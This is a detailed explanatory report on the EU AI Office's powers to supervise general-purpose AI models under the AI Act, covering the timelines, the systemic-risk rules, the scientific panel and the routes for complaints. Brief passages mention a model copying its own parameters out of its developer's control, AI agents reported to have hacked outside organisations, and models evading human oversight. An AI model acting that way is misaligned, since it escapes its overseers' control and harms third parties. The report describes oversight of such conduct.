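# The EU AI Office's powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models and enforce the AI Act

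## What the AI Office is and whom it supervises

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. These large models can do many kinds of work. They run chatbots and coding agents, and other companies build products on them. The Office's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

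The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3(47) of the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any mention of the AI Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The Office's staff supervise companies, but the Commission makes any decision that binds them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July, shortly before enforcement began. The amendments leave the duties of model developers almost unchanged but give the Office more to do in other areas. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended wording with the changes marked.

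### General-purpose models and their providers

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters, and the model is the trained component inside it. Rules for systems depend largely on what the system is for, but the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for general-purpose models apply however the model is eventually used.

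Article 3(63) describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Because this definition gives developers nothing to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on a large body of data. A model that exceeds the threshold can still fall outside the rules if its abilities are narrow, such as one trained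 with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. The rules also cover models below the threshold that can handle a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

They also define what counts as one model. A model begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and it remains the same model whatever the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. A developer that makes three successive releases from one pre-training run therefore has one model to document, and must keep the documentation current through all three.

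The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for money or for free. A company that commissions a model from a contractor and then releases it is the provider, as is a developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by someone else. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU in the course of business, for example as a download, through an API, or as a website chatbot or mobile app.

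Article 2(1) covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established, so an American or Chinese developer with European customers has the same duties as a French one. The guidelines extend this to models that reach the EU indirectly. For example, a developer outside the EU might supply a model to another non-EU company, which then sells a product containing the model to Europeans. The developer still counts as the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU. If it has, the company that brought the product to Europe takes on the provider's duties.

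A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting its model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Office on the provider's behalf. If it has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. The Office therefore has a contact in the EU and a source of documentation, but the model itself stays wherever the provider keeps it.

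Companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 if the original is a model with systemic risk (a class with extra duties), and a third of 10^23 otherwise. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore lower the threshold for its customers. For now the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold, and a modifier that reaches it has to document only its own changes and the data used for them. If the original was a model with systemic risk, however, the modified one is too, and its new provider takes on the extra duties.

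It is less clear whether the Act covers models that developers only use internally. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles) exempts a model used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The European Commission says that some duties still apply during development, including notification, documentation and the assessment of systemic risk. However, it limits this to models "intended for" the market, so it is debatable whether those duties apply to an advanced model that its developer uses in-house and has no settled plan to release.

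### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. In substance, the Act defines this as a risk of large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

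Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

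Providers must include in that total the compute used for pre-training, later fine-tuning and generating any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), the compute used to produce the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the presumption's threshold. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

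Article 52 requires the provider to report its own model within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. Because developers allocate computing resources in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The Office can therefore receive a notification well before there is a finished model to examine.

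The provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should send benchmark results, or forecasts of them. It is also strongly advised to add details of the model's design and training. It cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good mitigations still poses the risk that the mitigations address. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties are treated as having applied since the day the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

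The Commission can designate models that the presumption does not cover, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include measured capabilities, the number of users and access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision and every six months after that, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. In that case the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the provider can be fined for failing to notify.

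The 10^25 threshold has been in dispute for some time. In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and tens of models looked set to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The July amendment did not change the threshold.

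Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Until the threshold changes, more and more models will cross it without being close to the most advanced, because the threshold is fixed while high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models of the day. Each of their providers can either accept the extra duties or argue to the Office that the presumption is wrong, and both create work for the Office.

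### The duties it can enforce

Article 53 places four duties on the provider of every general-purpose model. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rights holders' notices that opt their works out of text and data mining. And it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using a template from the Office.

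Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on against attack. The European Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly. The term covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, and gives the example of a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control.

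Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53 and from the duty to appoint a representative. The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use, or a requirement to get an extra licence above a certain number of users, disqualifies the model. The parameters must also be public, and the provider may not charge for access. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

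The Act states these duties in general terms. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice or by other adequate means that the Commission assesses.

### Who enforces them

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National regulators therefore cannot fine a developer for a missing training summary. Member states are represented on the AI Board. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, inform it before acting on a warning from the scientific panel, and then keep it informed of the measures taken. Osborne Clarke's text of these articles does not give the Board a veto.

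National market surveillance authorities, which police products in each country, can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can apply to the Office, which must provide any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

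National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Office supervises those that a company builds on its own model and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer that builds a chatbot on its own model is therefore subject to the Office's supervision under two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the chatbot. For the chatbot, the Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties until the company complies, under powers added in July 2026. Articles 91 to 93, which govern the model, provide for neither.

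*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers over models as designed to escalate in sequence, from information requests through evaluations to corrective measures. The AI Act's articles do not always require that order. The Office must find the provider's information insufficient before it tests a model for compliance, but it can go straight to testing when it is investigating a systemic risk. A provider can also be fined before the end of the sequence, for giving a misleading answer or refusing access. Removal from the market is arguably the most severe power, because it could cost a provider with large European revenues more than the largest fine.

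| Power | Article | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | 91(2), 92(7), 93(2) | Talks with the provider before the Commission uses a formal power |
| Request for information | 91 | A demand for the provider's documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | 92 | Tests of the model by the Office or appointed experts, with access that can extend to source code |
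| Binding commitments | 93(3) | A decision that makes the provider's own offers to reduce a systemic risk legally binding |
| Corrective measures | 93(1)(a) and (b) | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to mitigate a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has brought to light |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | Limits on the model's availability in the EU, or its removal from the market |

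## When each duty and power began to apply

The duties of model providers and the powers to enforce them began a year apart. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 113 gives its parts different starting dates. Any provision the article does not list starts on 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text of Article 113 and of Article 111, which covers systems and models already on the market.

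Under Article 113, the model providers' duties in Chapter V applied from 2 August 2025. The article does not list Chapter IX, which contains the powers to request information, test models and order measures, so those powers began on the default date of 2 August 2026. Fines for model providers come under Article 101, in the chapter on penalties. The rest of that chapter applied from August 2025, but Article 113 makes an exception for Article 101, so the power to fine also began on 2 August 2026.

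| Date | What began or begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, and the Commission's power to decide which models have systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over model providers, including fines, and transparency rules for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
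| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

### The year between duties and powers

Article 113 gives no reason for the gap, which arose because the legislators set the model duties to apply a year before the general date but left the powers to begin on that date. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes the year as an adjustment period for providers. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepted that providers might need time to adapt their procedures. It also noted that outside organisations able to evaluate models were still developing and might use inconsistent methods at first. The Office also had to prepare, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement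 powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions the structures and skills that the Office built up before August 2026.

In the meantime, because Article 52 is in Chapter V, the Commission could already designate a model as having systemic risk, or rule on a provider's argument that its model had none. It expected any provider that had trained, was training or was planning such a model for release after 2 August to notify it by mid-August 2025. It invited providers who foresaw difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. Providers were also expected to work informally with the Office's technical staff, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, and the Office held technical compliance dialogues with them.

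During that year, the Office could not issue formal requests under Article 91, require access to a model, order corrections or impose fines. Article 53 already required providers to give the Office their technical documentation on request, so a provider that ignored such a request broke the law but faced no penalty at the time.

### Three models, three starting dates

Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply". Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains the extension as time for suppliers to adapt their models. A model qualifies only if it was first supplied in the EU before 2 August 2025, so one launched in the United States in June 2025 and in Europe that September does not.

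For example, the provider of a model first released in the EU in March 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and can be fined for breaching the model duties only after that. Even then, the Commission does not require the provider to retrain the model where it cannot undo past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must use its copyright policy and training summary to disclose and justify such gaps.

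It is unclear whether the provider of this model could refuse a formal information request before August 2027. Article 101 penalises a refusal separately from a breach of the model duties, while Article 111(3) postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without listing them. That phrase could be read to cover information requests or only Chapter V. Wilson Sonsini's client bulletin, WSGR Data Advisor, advises providers to determine which of their models are currently subject to the Office's enforcement, which implies that the firm thinks some are not.

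The provider of a model released in October 2025 had to meet the duties in Article 53 from the day of release, with no extension. If the model had systemic risk, some duties began earlier, because the Commission expects providers to assess risk from the start of the large pre-training run. For a model in training that summer, those duties began on 2 August 2025. The provider could first be fined on 2 August 2026, ten months after release.

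The same duties apply to a model released in September 2026, and the Commission can pursue a fine for a breach from the day of release. The rules for such proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### Whether the Commission can fine conduct from the first year

The law does not settle whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that ended before the Commission had the power to fine. Suppose a provider released a model in October 2025 without a training summary and published one in May 2026. The provider breached a binding duty for seven months, but the breach ended before the fining power began.

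The argument for fining conduct before August 2026 is that the duties were already law. According to the Commission's guidelines, the lack of enforcement in the first year did not affect those duties. The Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allows fines for conduct up to five years old and makes no exception for conduct before August 2026.

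But a limitation period only determines how long the Commission may wait. It cannot attach a penalty to conduct that carried none at the time, and an implementing regulation cannot override Article 113, which kept Article 101 from applying until 2 August 2026. Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights also rules out a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force when the offence took place, and the Court of Justice has applied the principle of non-retroactivity to competition fines, which closely resemble fines under Article 101. The Commission has said it plans to fine providers who are "not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026, and the provider in the example was compliant by then. The case against a fine therefore looks stronger, although the Court has not yet ruled on the point.

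If the summary was still missing on 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine the provider for the time since then. It is unclear whether the ten earlier months can increase the fine, because Article 101 makes the duration of an infringement a factor in setting the amount but does not specify when to start counting.

Incidents close to the date could raise both problems. For example, a model might cause a serious incident in July 2026 because of weak safeguards, and its provider might still not have reported it by late August. The weak safeguards in July fall within the first year. The Commission would have a stronger case over the failure to report, which continued after its powers began, and over the weak safeguards if the provider left them unchanged after that date. It can also use its new powers to ask about events in July, and a misleading answer would be a new infringement.

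### When a new version counts as a new model

The extension to August 2027 makes the distinction between a new version and a new model important to developers. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission treats all of a developer's versions from one pre-training run as a single model, and the one-third compute test applies only to other companies' modifications.

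This broad definition adds to the work of a provider whose model came out after August 2025 but reduces it for an older model, because the guidelines apply the extension to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On the Commission's reading, a developer could therefore train its March 2025 model much further, release the result under a new name in September 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply. A model from a new large pre-training run would not qualify for the extension.

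That rule is generous if later training can change a model substantially, and there is evidence that it can. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that quickly altered the capabilities of openly available models by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. It also advises companies to consider whether a significant change has produced a new model. The guidelines make that question irrelevant for the original developer, but a court might still consider it, since the guidelines do not bind courts and Article 111(3) does not define when a changed model is still the same model.

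A company that modifies another developer's older model can have less time to comply than that developer. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* confirms that a modified model benefits from the extension if both it and the original were on the market before 2 August 2025, and that neither benefits if both came later. If another company modifies an older model after that date, and the change is large enough to make that company a provider, it has placed its own model on the market too late for the extension, at least on the wording of Article 111(3). Its duties apply at once, while the original developer can make equally large changes and keep the extension.

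The Commission acknowledges that distillation, merging the parameters of several models and quantisation (storing parameters at lower precision) make it hard to say where one model ends. It therefore defines "model" broadly, but this still leaves room for argument over a small model trained largely from scratch on an older model's outputs. The Office needs to know which pre-training run lies behind each release. Product names don't show this in these cases, and often only the developer can tell the Office.

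### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers over models began. Its largest effect on the timetable was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. For systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the European Union delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

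Model providers got no such delay. The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, 88 to 94 or 101, and it left the August 2027 deadline for older models in place. Its one change to Chapter V was to Article 56, which had allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice through an implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that option on the ground that the codes have limited legal effect anyway.

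### The Office's added supervision of AI systems

The Omnibus also enlarged the Office's role in supervising finished AI systems. The original Act already required the Office to monitor systems that a provider builds on its own model. The new Article 75 makes the Office the only supervisor of these systems and extends its authority to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. The Article also covers AI systems that are, or form part of, the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

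National authorities still supervise some systems built on a group's own model, in areas where specialised supervisors already exist. These are AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities also supervise customers outside the group. If a bank uses a chatbot from an AI developer, the Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the bank's use of the chatbot.

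This supervision began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The same law delayed the high-risk rules, so for now the Office has extensive powers to enforce a fairly short list of duties. These are mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

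During an inspection, officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They need a national court's authorisation for the inspection if national law requires it. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Office can also order a company to preserve data, and it can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. If a national authority suspects an infringement, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

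These powers may also matter for models. The Office can use information it collects about a system only for the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the duties for models. An inspection concerning a chatbot could therefore produce evidence about the underlying model, even though the Commission has no power to inspect premises to investigate models. The Commission must state the subject and purpose of each inspection, and it is untested whether it could rely on such evidence in a case against the model's provider. Sharing information between the AI Act and the DSA is more restricted, because a recital of the Omnibus allows it only if the company agrees.

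The procedural regulation for models does not cover these cases, so the Commission has drafted a separate one. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the nine-article draft, which the Commission published for comment on 12 October 2026. The draft covers companies' access to the evidence against them, the protection of business secrets, and limitation periods. As in proceedings about models, a company's outside advisers would get full access to the file, but its own staff would not. Comments closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. The Office's powers over systems do not depend on that adoption. The Omnibus makes the rules on access to the file optional. It requires the Commission to specify how limitation periods work, but the five-year period is already in the Act.

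## What can start an inquiry: expert alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The Commission can use its powers over a model without first receiving a complaint. Article 89 of the AI Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, allows the AI Office to take the action needed to monitor providers' compliance, including their adherence to approved codes of practice. Recital 164 confirms that it can investigate possible infringements. But much of what the Office would need to know about happens inside a few companies, most of them outside the EU, so the Act gives some outsiders a formal way to report problems to it. The scientific panel has the most elaborate one.

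### Who sits on the scientific panel

The panel advises the Office and national authorities on systemic risks, model classification and ways of testing models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel regulation, limits the panel to 60 experts serving renewable two-year terms. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced a full panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Candidates needed proven scientific impact and either a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, according to the Maltese authority MDIA.

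If enough qualified people apply, the Commission must appoint to the panel between one and three nationals of each EU member state and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the three other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA). Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission's published member list includes nationals of all 27 member states, Norway and Iceland. Eleven members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. In its comments on the draft rules, the Future of Life Institute supported places for non-Europeans because expertise on advanced AI risks is scarce everywhere. It pointed out that Europeans would still decide any majority vote.

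The members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Experts serve in a personal capacity. During their term, they may not have a job or contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if it could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

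The rules do much less to separate the panel from the Commission. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and has to agree to them. The Commission also chooses which members work on each task, and it pays them only for tasks the Office has requested. One member, Alessandro Abate, is also the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. These ties are harmless, even useful, when the Office wants advice, but they are more of a problem if the panel wants action that the Office is reluctant to take.

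### How a qualified alert works

The panel's formal way to prompt the Office is a qualified alert. Under Article 90, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. For example, the first ground would cover evidence that a model gives usable help with making a pathogen, and the second would cover evidence that a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations matches the best models. Neither ground requires the panel to show that the provider has broken the law.

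Members can start drafting an alert at any time without a request from the Office, but they would be unpaid for this work under the pay rules. To issue the alert, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against the alert, unless the panel uses a silence procedure, in which anyone who does not object counts as agreeing. The panel regulation requires the rules of procedure to cover this procedure.

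The alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can also include other relevant information, such as material the panel has gathered itself. The panel uses a secure interface to send, correct or withdraw the alert.

The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use any of its powers under Articles 91 to 93 to request information, evaluate the model or order measures. If it decides to use none of them, it closes the alert. The two weeks run from receipt of a complete alert, and an alert stops counting as complete whenever the Office asks for more information. Two weeks is enough time to decide whether to ask the provider questions, but very little time to establish whether a model endangers the EU.

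If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The secretariat, in consultation with the chair, then appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads the work) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures.

An alert does not oblige the Office to act, because Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. This discretion is reasonable because an alert can rest on suspicion, and the Commission, unlike the panel, has to defend any measure in court and find the staff to carry it out.

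These reasons do not explain why the Office can close an alert without justifying its decision. When a national authority asks the Office to look into an AI system under its supervision, the European Union's July amendment requires the Office to take "utmost account" of the request and to give its reasons if it declines. The panel regulation requires neither for an alert, even one backed by all 60 experts. It also does not require the Office to tell the Board about a closed alert, since the Office must inform the Board only before taking measures.

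The panel can still object informally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that its leaders took part in the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. They could ask about a closed alert at such a meeting. They could say less in public, because members may not disclose confidential information from their work.

### How the panel obtains information

The panel itself cannot demand documents from a provider. A rapporteur can ask the Commission to do so, with the backing of at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

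The Office has two weeks to weigh the request against the provider's interest in protecting its trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons, and it must report regularly to the Board on all such requests. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send.

The provider's answers go only to the rapporteur and two contributors, for a limited time, after the rapporteur has explained how they will keep the material confidential. The Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security risk. These limits protect commercial secrets, but if the panel obtained documents to prepare an alert, only three members could read them. Under the voting rule, at least 28 others would have to vote for the alert without having read the documents.

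Members who start an alert on their own initiative may face a further obstacle, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can make the request. Unless the Commission appoints one, the panel might have to rely on public evidence or on what its members know from their own research.

### What the panel has done so far

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts during the 12 months before its own powers began. But it did not appoint the panel until ten of those months had passed.

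On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed recent incidents in which developers lost control of models. They also discussed technical developments in monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

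The panel then contributed questions to the Office's information requests to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This was quicker and simpler than the formal route through a rapporteur and 20 supporters, but it depended on the Office already wanting to request information. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel began planning its work on evaluations and the main systemic risks, and the Office invited members to suggest further topics.

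By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any qualified alert or mentioned one in its accounts of the October and November meetings. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the panel has issued none. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but the panel regulation does not specify whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation.

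### Panel members who test models for developers

Some of the people best placed to judge an advanced model work for organisations that test models for the companies that make them. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and another member, Hjalmar Wijk, has been a researcher at METR. Both organisations have tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR, among others, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight.

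The panel regulation bars an expert from having a contract with a provider, but does not mention contracts between a provider and the expert's employer. An expert whose employer depends on a provider for early access to models could hesitate to vote for an alert against that provider. An expert whose employer tests models could also be too willing to vote for an alert, since alarm about models creates work for testers. An expert acting as rapporteur might also read confidential documents from a competitor of a company their employer works with.

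The regulation addresses these worries mainly through disclosure and case-by-case management. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the secretariat has to identify and manage conflicts. The Commission takes conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. If it appoints a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must consider whether this would compromise the member's current work for the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else. It can dismiss members who break the rules. The panel's size also helps, since a conflicted member has only one of 60 votes.

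The safeguards against conflicts of interest are weakest when the panel votes on an alert. The regulation does not expressly ban members with a conflict from voting, and leaves the details to the panel's rules of procedure. A strict rule on voting would have few drawbacks. Keeping everyone with a conflict off the panel would have a lot more, because few people outside the developers have tested the most advanced models.

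### Complaints, whistleblowers and official reports

The other routes to the Office don't require a vote, and most are open to people or companies with first-hand knowledge of a model.

| Route | Who can use it | What the Office must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a model | Downstream providers, under their own names | Tell the complainant if the complaint is ineligible |
| Whistleblower report | People with a professional link to a provider, anonymously if they wish | Keep the person's identity confidential |
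| Serious-incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk, who must file it | No set response |
| Request about a model | National market surveillance authorities | No deadline for using its powers |

Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, have a right under Article 89(2) to complain that a model provider has breached any of its duties in Articles 53 to 55. For example, a company that sells a contract-review tool might complain that its supplier will not explain the limits of the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complainant has to email a signed form that explains why it qualifies and gives enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. Article 89 sets no deadline for handling complaints and does not require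 the Office to investigate.

Few companies may want to use this channel. The Commission promises confidentiality, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused provider can see the file when it exercises its rights of defence. A small company would therefore be formally accusing a supplier it may be unable to replace.

People who build nothing on the model have no equivalent right. The Office runs a general complaint tool, open to any person or organisation, but it covers AI systems under the Office's supervision and expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who believes a developer ignored her opt-out from text and data mining cannot use either channel. She can still write to the Office, which can act on its own initiative, but she has no formal standing as a complainant. The same is true of an academic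 who finds a dangerous capability in a model, unless a panel member takes up the finding.

The whistleblower tool covers models as well as systems. The Commission launched it in late November 2025 for people such as employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can submit documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Their reports could give the Office facts that a provider would not volunteer, such as an alarming test result or an incident it decided not to report.

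For the first eight months, however, people who used the tool had no legal protection if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning about this and its assurance that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026. The directive works through the national laws of the member states, so it might not help an engineer in California much if their American employer found out. Anonymity would probably protect such a person more.

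Serious-incident reports should be the most direct source, since the provider usually knows first and in most detail what went wrong. But the facts it reports could lead to an inquiry into its own conduct. The reliance on providers extends beyond incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results independently. Until it can, a leak or a press report may be the only sign that a provider has left something out.

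National authorities can ask for action over a model and for the panel's help with their own investigations. The Office decides within two weeks whether that help is necessary and proportionate, taking into account how much work the panel can handle. Under the July amendment, a member state may have to pay for the experts' time at the Commission's rate.

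## Requests for documents and information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The procedural regulation (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) allows the Commission to do this before it opens proceedings, so a company that receives a request is not necessarily under formal investigation.

### What the Commission can demand

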